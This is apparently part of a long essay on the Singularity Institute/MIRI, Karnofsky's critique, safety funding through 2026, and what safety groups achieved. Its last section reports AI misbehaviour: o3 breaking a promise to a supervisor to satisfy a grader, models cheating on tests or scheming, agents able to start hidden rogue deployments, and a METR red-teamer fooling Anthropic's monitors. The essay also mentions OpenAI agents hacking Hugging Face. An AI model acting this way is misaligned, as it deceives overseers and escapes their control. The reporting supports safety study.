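Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's theory would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before weaker programs had changed the world so much that theories from 2012 were useless. AGI's intelligence would also have to be separate from its friendliness. Developers of existing programs such as Siri judged intelligence only by whether the program helped people, so friendliness might come as part of any successful design. He saw an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

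Muehlhauser replied that the case for the research did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, and that research can improve the odds that they will, so it should begin now. He also said Karnofsky had misunderstood the team the institute wanted to assemble. It would consist of experts on how different AI designs affect the things people value, and they would drop any line of work that stopped looking useful.

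Karnofsky pointed out that this broad aim makes the institute's purpose more plausible but its performance harder to check. Donors can check whether a group with one narrow task delivers the particular results it promised. If a group promises to do whatever reduces AI risk, donors have to trust its people, so he thought they should expect those people to be more impressive.

The 90% figure now looks wrong, since the largest AI companies employ researchers to work on misaligned goals. Karnofsky was more accurate about the institute's own theories. In 2016 the technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, reviewed the institute's mathematical research on how to design reliable agents. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's systems, led to AI that transformed the world within 20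 years.

### The evidence about the organisation

One of Karnofsky's complaints about the institute as a place to donate was that he could find few impressive endorsements. Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were supporters, but from their talks at the Singularity Summit he suspected that both disagreed with its main argument. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with expecting AGI to be catastrophic by default. In 2011, staff had given Karnofsky a better example, Jaan Tallinn, who had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas, found none and became a donor. Muehlhauser said that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements.

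Karnofsky was more troubled by the lack of feedback. The institute had published a strategic plan, but the plan's only clear goals were basic ones, such as designing a new website. In 2011 he had suggested that if the institute's staff had unusual insight into AI, they should prove it by selling something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. They answered that publishing knowledge generally useful for building AGI could work directly against their mission. They had a point, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of research on machine translation.

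Supporters sometimes cited Yudkowsky's essays on rationality as evidence of the staff's ability. Karnofsky had enjoyed the essays, but said good essays about basketball don't show that the writer can play. Muehlhauser replied that rationality is only a weak predictor of success, though he conceded that the institute's leaders had often been irrational about running an organisation. Karnofsky also thought the staff spent most of their time on work other than AI research. Muehlhauser explained that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year, and the institute had to attract supporters before it could pay for one.

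The last complaint was about the theft of $118,803 by two former employees, equal to 22% of the institute's $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky dated the theft to 2009, while Muehlhauser, in one comment, dated it to 2010. By July 2012 the institute had won court judgments for the full amount and had recovered several thousand dollars. It had also merged its bank accounts, and at least three staff members now checked them regularly.

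### Giving to the only group in a field

Roko had argued in 2010 that the institutes deserved support because nobody else was doing the work. Karnofsky rejected that reasoning in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He said he would be extremely wary of a group that seemed badly suited to its task, even if he fully shared its aims and saw nobody else pursuing them. He thought people overrate ambitious projects because the ones they have heard of are mostly the ones that worked. Like multifoliaterose, he recommended a donor-advised fund for existential risk. He argued that the incentive this created would, on its own, probably do more for the institute's mission than a donation.

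If the institute did not improve, donors who withheld money would need somewhere better to give it. Wei Dai asked Karnofsky to describe an organisation that would meet his standard, and to estimate the chance of one appearing within five or ten years if many of the institute's donors moved their money into funds. Dai was right to ask, because the value of waiting depends on what would happen if donors did so. Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform the institute than to replace it, since it already had donors, talent and years of experience with an unusually awkward cause. He admitted that it also had a somewhat bad reputation, which a new group would not have. He said that if a more effective and equally flexible group did appear, the institute should probably close and try to pass on its supporters and best people.

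The incentive also works only if an organisation can improve without more money. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. Before then, the institute had no strategic plan, no working donor database and no list of the research problems it was studying, and it ignored its accountant's recommendations. By the time he commented, it had all three and was putting the accountant's advice into practice. He described this as only a "basic" level of function.

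Another commenter said none of this could have happened if donors had waited to see improvements first. Muehlhauser disagreed, although he was the one asking for donations. The list of research problems had taken him 16 hours to write, and much of the rest was standard advice from a beginner's guide to running a non-profit. When he called the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had asked for their advice before. The other commenter pointed out that the people who made the changes, including Muehlhauser, had cost money to hire.

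Both were partly right. The reforms were cheap, so a charity in the institute's position could have made many of them on a smaller income. But the reforms began eight months before Karnofsky's post, while donors were still giving, and new managers carried them out. They are evidence that good management helps, but not that withholding money would have produced it.

Karnofsky would not take his view "to the furthest extreme", because he found the argument for giving the institute some funding stronger than the argument for giving it as much as it had. Individual donors can't easily act on such advice. If all of them had stopped giving, the institute would have had nothing, even if each had counted on the others to keep it funded.

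The Singularity Institute's supporters kept funding it, so Karnofsky's advice to withhold money was never really tested. In 2015, before his organisation had given it a grant, the institute spent $1.65 million, according to Open Philanthropy, about three times what it spent in 2011.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

In January 2014 Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) recorded a long conversation about existential risk. By then the institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Karnofsky said there was not nearly enough funding for existential risks, and that he had revised some, but not all, of his criticisms of MIRI. He still thought AGI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well.

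Yudkowsky didn't believe that the importance of the cause settled where the next donation should go, either. After a successful MIRI fundraiser, he had told people that the next dollar would do more good at the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation that MIRI had helped to launch. He also guessed that research on AI risk would run short of good uses for money at perhaps $10 million a year.

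Karnofsky explained his larger change of mind in the 2016 account for Open Philanthropy. In 2012 he had assumed that some experts had strong arguments against MIRI but weren't bothering to make them, and his best guess was that those arguments involved tools and agents. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

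The reception of *Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, surprised Karnofsky more than anything else. He thought its message was very close to MIRI's and had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it received much praise, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that the problem was real, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools. He concluded that the field had no experts of the kind he had been waiting for, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

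This undermines one of his main reasons for caution in 2012, since the lack of endorsements was much weaker evidence than he thought. It doesn't follow that donors should have given MIRI more at the time. Karnofsky said that MIRI had become better run, but his own organisation expressed serious doubts about MIRI's research when it made its first grant to the group.

### The grants to MIRI

Before making that grant, Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers and eight outside academics review MIRI's recent work. One staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers found most of the work difficult but unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had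 made progress, because they would not have enough time for discussion.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. It was unsure of its assessment, and it wanted to reward MIRI for describing the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when few others paid attention. It also believed that MIRI had done good in ways that would have been hard to predict. This is a problem for the approach Karnofsky took in 2012, because a donor who insists on seeing results first will miss that sort of benefit.

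The grants grew quickly, as the table of general support shows.

| Year | Amount | Period | How Open Philanthropy arrived at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Chose it over a larger grant because of doubts about the research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Raised its support mainly after one very positive outside review |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Used a committee on effective altruism grants |
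| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Combined the judgments of the same committee |

In Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the funder explained that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, but it now saw a better case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, because it had made several others in the field. (It funded OpenAI that year as well.)

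It is harder to connect the 2020 grant with results. Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic arguments for and against MIRI much as before. According to MIRI (2020), $1.46 million of the money came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, and Open Philanthropy's support would cover roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. With a further $150,000 that Open Philanthropy gave for retraining programmers to work on AI safety, the five grants come to about $14.8 million.

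### Tools and agents by 2026

In April 2023 people on the Effective Altruism Forum debated who had been right about tools. One commenter in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* thought both sides had been fairly wrong. AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side expected, but it hardly acted on its own, which fitted his narrower claim that AI did not have to be an agent. Another commenter believed developers were on course to build the sort of agents MIRI had worried about, and promised to admit a serious mistake if, in five years, the best systems were still "basically autocomplete" and could not take long series of actions without a person involved.

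In 2026 companies sell the general public AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Karnofsky was wrong to expect that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI, and Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were right that developers would have good reasons to let software act. Ordinary companies build agents because customers want to hand over work, and the same companies employ safety researchers, whereas Karnofsky had pictured the builder of an agent as someone greedy for power who ignored all advice about safety.

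Karnofsky was right that advice can be separated from action. A language model can just answer questions, and developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out its instructions. He may also have been right that tools are safer, since the popularity of agents is not evidence of their safety. But he had expected people to be able to inspect a tool's reasoning. By 2016 he accepted that deep learning made this extremely hard, and that agents might be easier to build than tools.

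His argument that the institute was making things worse relied on developers building tools by default and the institute drawing people away from them. Since commercial developers were going to build agents anyway, studying how agents go wrong looks more like preparing for them than encouraging them. His complaints about how the institute was run don't depend on his prediction about tools.

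## How many such organisations there are, and what happens when one closes

Roko called the two institutes "the only people" working to prevent unfriendly AI, which was nearly true in July 2010, when they had about ten full-time staff between them.

There are no longer only a few such organisations. A count from September 2025 found 68 active organisations doing technical research on AI safety, with the equivalent of 620 full-time staff, and another 45 working on policy, forecasting or campaigning, with the equivalent of 489. The person who made the count estimated a total of about 400 people for 2022.

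These figures are rough. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several others appear on both lists, so there are fewer than 113 separate organisations. The lists include government offices, university groups as small as one person, and safety teams inside AI companies (40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI). People at some of the listed groups corrected the numbers, some up and some down. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had about 18 technical researchers rather than the 10 listed, and one of them pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks. Even if the true total were half as large, it would be dozens of times the 2010 figure.

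An organisation can still be nearly alone in its speciality. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyse the incident. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million the previous November from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this kind of infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He was talking about a group he funds. He may well be right that companies and governments would not have paid for it, but another donor might have.

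### How much money the field has

Funding has grown even faster than staff. The figures in the table come from different people and cover different things, so they show only the scale of the change.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | $0.5 million | The Singularity Institute's yearly costs |
| 2017 | $9 million | An estimate of all spending on AI safety |
| 2019 | $40 million | Spending by effective altruists, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money |
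| 2025 | About $550 million | Grants by eight funders |
| 2026 | About $1.8 billion | Expected grants by nine funders |

The last two rows add up the entries in a 2026 list of funders, and many of those entries are best guesses. The list counts some money twice, because some funders give through others. It leaves out government budgets and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Coefficient Giving makes up $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives slightly different figures, for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (which includes training new people). Coefficient committed $168 million to these in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Some of these grants cover several years, such as $68 million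 over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, so the commitments are larger than what grantees spend in a year.

AI companies deal in much larger sums. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). That is about 45 times what the nine funders expected to give all year. Roko's premise that other people will build powerful AI whatever the safety organisations do is stronger than in 2010, though his premise about "the only people" is now false.

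Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and critic of the field, has mapped hundreds of groups that want to strictly regulate or halt advanced AI, and argues that much of their money comes from a few effective altruist donors. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that those donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Opponents of regulation use her work as evidence of organised influence, but the amount is believable, since Coefficient alone committed over $500 million in 2024 and 2025.

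However, this figure is a critic's estimate of what several donors have given over many years, so it is not comparable with one year of a company's spending. It also combines research and campaigning, although a donor who pays for tests of AI models may not want a halt to AI. The donors she names include Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and some of the money he promised never arrived.

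### A formula for replacement

How much an organisation lowers the risk, P_removed − P_kept in the earlier formula, depends partly on whether somebody else would take over its work. A rough calculation needs five quantities:

- r is how much the organisation lowers the risk in each year of work.
- T is the number of years left in which such work can matter.
- p is the chance that closing the organisation leads to a successor.
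- q is the successor's quality, which is 1 if it does the work equally well and 2 if it does twice as much good each year.
- d is the delay, in years, before the successor is working properly.

The difference is then:

P_removed − P_kept = r × [T − p × q × (T − d)]

Suppose the existing organisation would lower the risk by r per year for T years, or r × T in total. If it closes, a successor appears after d years with probability p and is q times as effective, so its average contribution is p × q × r × (T − d). If the existing organisation does some good, closing it lowers the risk only when p × q × (1 − d/T) is greater than 1.

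The table is for an organisation that lowers the risk by 0.002 percentage points a year. As in the earlier worked example, this adds up to 0.02 points over ten years, and a catastrophe would kill eight billion people.

| Years left | Chance of a successor | Quality | Delay | Reduction lost (points) | Average reduction gained (points) | Effect of closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 2 | 2 years | 0.02 | 0.0256 | About 450,000 lives saved |
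| 10 | 50% | 1.2 | 3 years | 0.02 | 0.0084 | About 930,000 lives lost |
| 3 | 80% | 2 | 2 years | 0.006 | 0.0032 | About 220,000 lives lost |

In the top row, closure helps because a much better successor will probably appear soon. In the middle row, the successor would also be better, but it is less likely to appear and would take longer, so closure hurts. The bottom row has the same successor as the top row but only three years to use it. A donor who expects very powerful AI soon therefore has less reason to close a mediocre organisation in the hope of a good one. Coefficient Giving thinks such AI may arrive within the next few years.

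If an organisation raises the risk, r is negative and the test is reversed. Closing it helps unless a successor is likely and harmful enough to cause as much expected damage in the time left.

The chance p covers only successors that would not have appeared anyway. In 2010 multifoliaterose hoped that something better would replace the institutes, but had no evidence that they were keeping newcomers out. Later events suggest they were not. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge was founded in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016, all while the Singularity Institute (later called MIRI) stayed open.

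When money is plentiful, a donor can fund a better group without closing the old one. Closure makes more sense when the old group does harm or is holding on to something scarce, such as the few people who can do the work.

In 2012 Wei Dai asked Karnofsky how likely a better organisation was to appear within five or ten years, which was in effect asking for p and d. The answer depends on what is scarce at the time. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (mariushobbhahn, 2023), the founder of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argued that jobs were scarce. He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. He thought little would be lost if more than half of new groups failed, because their staff would have learned something and could try to join groups that were doing well.

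He admitted that he was biased, because he had just started such a group, and that he based his range on impressions of his own hiring and of other people's rejections. Still, if he was even roughly right, when an organisation closed in 2023 there were people who could do its work and many others who wanted to, but they had difficulty finding an employer.

By 2026, though, Coefficient Giving said there were more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a lack of staff time was the main limit on its own giving. It had also become much quicker. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He wanted to start an institute that would get leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

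Coefficient now sees creating missing organisations as part of its job. It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new group under the researcher Geoffrey Irving, and launched a programme called Project Tailwind to find more founders. This makes a successor more likely, but it shortens only part of the delay. Coefficient points out that organisations need time to hire and make plans, so money they receive today is worth more than money in two years.

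### What followed four real losses

Between 2022 and 2025 the field lost a major funder and a well-known institute, and two other organisations changed direction. None of these cases is a clean test of whether others replace what is lost, because the field was growing at the same time, from about 400 people in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Coefficient's commitments also doubled between 2024 and 2025. People who lost their jobs were mostly looking for work in an expanding field, so we can't tell from their experience what would happen if a group closed while everyone else was making cuts. Nobody measured how any of the losses affected the risk itself.

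Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 and planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. Its head was Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who had disagreed with Karnofsky about Pascal's Mugging in 2010.

The fund's staff resigned on 10 November that year, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Groups that had already received their money could not be sure of keeping it. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people want, decided to return $1.25 million.

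Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost grants to apply to it, but paused most of its new commitments in this area while it worked out what it could afford. Beckstead moved to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. His colleagues Leopold Aschenbrenner and Avital Balwit joined OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively.

Replacement was slower for organisations that did not exist yet. Ten months after the collapse, mariushobbhahn listed it among the possible reasons why the field was short of money. He suspected that funders were waiting for good proposals while potential founders hesitated because there was less funding. That fits a delay of about a year, though he offered this as a guess. This is the only one of the four cases in which many groups lost money at once, so it is probably the best guide to what losing a large donor would do, although a bigger donor was still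 there to help.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024 after a long administrative dispute with Oxford's philosophy faculty. The faculty stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. Lack of money was not the main reason for the closure, as Open Philanthropy had offered the institute up to about £13 million in 2018.

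Its founder, Nick Bostrom, set up the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. Anders Sandberg moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and Toby Ord stayed in Oxford, at the Martin School. Others had already left to start their own groups, including Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, and Stuart Armstrong, who co-founded Aligned AI.

The institute's largest offshoot, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had become independent in 2021, before the institute closed. The September 2025 count lists 40 staff for the centre and 10 for the old institute. The offshoots mostly do narrower work, and it is less clear whether anyone replaced the institute's more speculative research, which covered many threats and questions that few university departments would pay people to study.

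**The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).** MIRI stayed open. In late 2020 it said that the research programme it had pursued since 2017 had largely failed, and in January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise public communication and policy. Later that year its remaining "agent foundations" researchers, who studied the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, left to continue their work independently. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

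According to the count from that month, few people outside MIRI worked on its old speciality. MIRI's technical side had 10 people before the change, and the three other groups listed under agent foundations had eight in total: five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. The count leaves out people working alone, so the real drop was proportionally smaller than these figures suggest.

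The commenter from the Lifeboat Foundation seems to have been right in 2010 that the skills this field needs are rare and successors are hard to find. But an organisation's closure is a serious loss only if its work was valuable, and MIRI had stopped believing that its main programme would succeed in time.

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the government's standards agency, to test advanced AI models. Congress gave it $10 million in 2024. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. In June the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks, foreign AI systems, and helping American companies avoid burdensome regulation abroad.

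This successor was the same office, so it appeared with almost no delay, and it continued to test models for dangers such as hacking. Only its quality is in dispute. The change was a small loss for someone who worries mainly about AI helping terrorists, and a larger one for someone who wanted the government to prepare for AI that escapes human control. In the September 2025 count, the American office had 10 people and its British counterpart had 75 across the two lists. Berger told Smith that government institutes in general have struggled to keep staff, and that philanthropy can train people whom regulators might later hire.

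After the changes at the Future Fund and the US institute, some of the people or work ended up in AI companies or in a government office with different priorities. Any estimate of a closure's effect has to include these moves. If a safety researcher joins a company's safety team, the work may continue with better equipment, but there is one fewer outsider to check on that company. If the researcher joins a team that makes AI more capable, the closure may raise the risk even when a good successor appears.

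### One dominant donor

Coefficient accounts for about 70% of the listed grants in 2025 and just over half of those expected in 2026. Most of its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that other donors contributed over $200 million in 2025. That is about a fifth of what Coefficient gave to all its causes. But the couple's foundation expected to supply around $1 billion for AI in 2026.

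In 2010 Peter Thiel provided between a third and a half of the Singularity Institute's income. On these figures, the whole field now depends on one couple slightly more than the institute depended on him. If one organisation closes today, other groups can absorb its staff, provided that the main donor is still giving. If the main donor stopped, many groups would shrink together, and most of their possible successors would have been hoping for grants from the same donor, so p in the formula would fall for all of them at once.

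The field is better protected than the Singularity Institute was, which had less than a year's spending in reserve. Redwood is due more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch's grant lasts for three. Other donors are also increasing their funding. Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy people on their giving, expected to direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, expected to give $250 million.

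Organisations that depend on one donor also depend on its judgment. To move faster, Coefficient Giving now typically requires only one person besides a grant's main investigator to actively approve it. Its staff are experienced and include Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it. A group they turn down may still find another funder, but if they share a mistaken view of what reduces risk, that mistake will affect much of the field. Karnofsky complained in 2012 that donors asked too little of the institute. Coefficient can ask a great deal of its grantees, but few other donors are large enough to correct its mistakes.

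### Money that rises and falls with AI shares

Much of the field's future money depends on what AI companies are worth. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors, and the *New York Times* article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, said his stake was likely to be worth billions. (He has also said publicly that he worries AI is advancing too fast for society to control.)

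Anthropic and its staff have promised far more. As Canelakes explains, the promises come in three parts:

- The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November 2026. It has not said when it will distribute the money.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more. Most of them have to wait up to 180 days after the sale before they can give or sell their shares.
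- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price in the share sale. Anthropic's own filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

The first two parts were worth about $156 billion when the shares traded at roughly $95, and $144 billion two trading days later, when the shares had fallen to $87.64. That $12 billion drop is more than six times what the nine funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

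Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that charities for causes from global health to animal welfare are hoping for a share. The first $500,000 of a separate $50 million gift from Anthropic went to a San Francisco food bank, two groups that help homeless people and a firefighters' toy programme.

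Some of the employees' shares will sit in donor-advised funds, which multifoliaterose recommended in 2010 because they let donors wait. Canelakes notes that these funds have no yearly minimum payout, so the money may take even longer to reach working charities. By the calculation above, though, waiting does more harm when there is less time left.

Berger told Smith that new AI wealth might add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if donors spent a tenth of it annually. Stan (2026) concluded in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. A group that investigates Anthropic may soon rely on donors whose fortunes are in Anthropic shares. This could influence the group's work even if the donors never interfere, because the group knows where its next grant comes from.

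The field has already had one donor, Bankman-Fried, whose fortune disappeared in a few days. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) noted that the effective altruism movement was still reckoning with his collapse as it prepared for the new money. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund, asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person reported there that Anthropic's model Claude put the chance at 10%, but said they would have guessed higher. Chen suspects Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the field's other long-standing large donor, both have much of their wealth in AI.

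Another person replied to Chen that such a crash might not matter much, because money for safety would be worth less in a world where AI had slowed down. This is partly right, since a donor who owns AI shares is richest when AI is advancing quickly, which is also when the work is most urgent. But share prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to the risk. Chen's example was a government that shuts Anthropic down in favour of another company's AI. The field would then lose much of its expected money while someone else kept building the technology.

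## What safety organisations have done to reduce risk

When Roko assumed in 2010 that a group trying to lower the risk would succeed, there was little evidence either way. What safety organisations have produced is now well documented, but there is much less evidence on whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

### Attention

Vladimir Nesov argued in July 2010 that drawing attention to the problem was enough to make the Singularity Institute valuable. He expected some of the people it reached to make technical progress eventually, whether or not the institute could.

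The best evidence on this comes from a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents named the four most important influences on their careers, without a list to choose from. One of Coefficient's grant-makers reported the answers in March 2026, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing got 37 mentions, LessWrong 12, Nick Bostrom's writing 12, Toby Ord's 12, and the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Ord worked, nine. At most a quarter of respondents named any of these, and probably fewer, since some people probably named more than one. MIRI is not on the published list of common answers. Yudkowsky's essays seem to have mattered more than MIRI did, although MIRI paid his salary.

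Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* won over AI researchers, which surprised Karnofsky, and it also reached students. Marius Hobbhahn was given a copy during his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in computer science and machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety, and in 2023 he founded Apollo Research, which now tests the leading companies' models. The book and the Oxford institute behind it may have had less influence on his path than this sequence suggests. When Coefficient's grant-maker asked Hobbhahn what had mattered most, he named the people around him, his grants and a training programme, but not the book.

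multifoliaterose had suspected in 2010 that the institute had already reached nearly everyone it would appeal to. He was wrong about that. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, found LessWrong a few years later, after reading Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction at the age of 14.

According to *Best practices already exist*, 39 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. The post credits one employee of the campaign group ControlAI with getting Canadian MPs on record and triggering parliamentary hearings. It also says the number in Congress doubled every 5.5 months, which can't be right for the whole period. Starting from four members, that rate would give more than 600, and Congress has 535. Growth from four to 39 is closer to one doubling a year.

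Nesov's argument still has defenders, including a commenter under the March 2026 post who wrote that very little of the field's impact comes from its research and most comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what is at stake. But attention lowers the risk only if it leads people to do something useful. Other commenters disagreed over whether it had also helped to create the leading AI companies.

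### What independent groups have found

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training reinforces whatever scored well. A model may learn to do what its users want, or it may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. While the grader rewards the right things, the two look identical. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. Six of the eight researchers worked at Apollo and two at OpenAI. Their method had three steps:

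1. They used a language model to write thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos. In these, OpenAI's grader prefers one harmless coding style and users prefer the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the first style.

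The measure is a simple subtraction:

gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it) − (how often it uses that style when the grader prefers the opposite)

The gap is positive when a model sides with the grader and negative when it sides with the users. The researchers tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, all without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gap between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The growth in the grader's favour was large on some tasks, but on others it is unclear whether the gap grew.

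They then tested whether the model would break a promise, a more serious matter than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finished work, and 9% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

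The researchers checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. For one, the average gap on a single coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, the gap was 15 points with the training and 2 without. This is good evidence that the method detects something real, but weaker evidence about the models people use, because companies add safety training before release.

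In a shorter account of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* on OpenAI's website, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recommended looking for the problem during training as well as after release. OpenAI said there that it would keep working with Apollo but announced no change in how it trains models. An earlier joint project, described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), produced tests for models that pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else, and an early method of making them do it less. That method carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders, so the 2026 result gives some reason for caution about it.

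In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected them to get better at this within months.

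A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The researcher planned the attacks in private notes, whereas current models do their hardest thinking in writing that the company can read. METR concluded that monitors that also covered the notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR's progress report does not mention any repairs to the monitors.

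For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the first figure is uncertain, since it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

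A faster pace leaves less time to fix problems like the other two, and it bears on promises Anthropic has made. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also concluded that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The review's clearest effect so far has been on forecasts. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress, and that METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

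### Outside checks on AI companies

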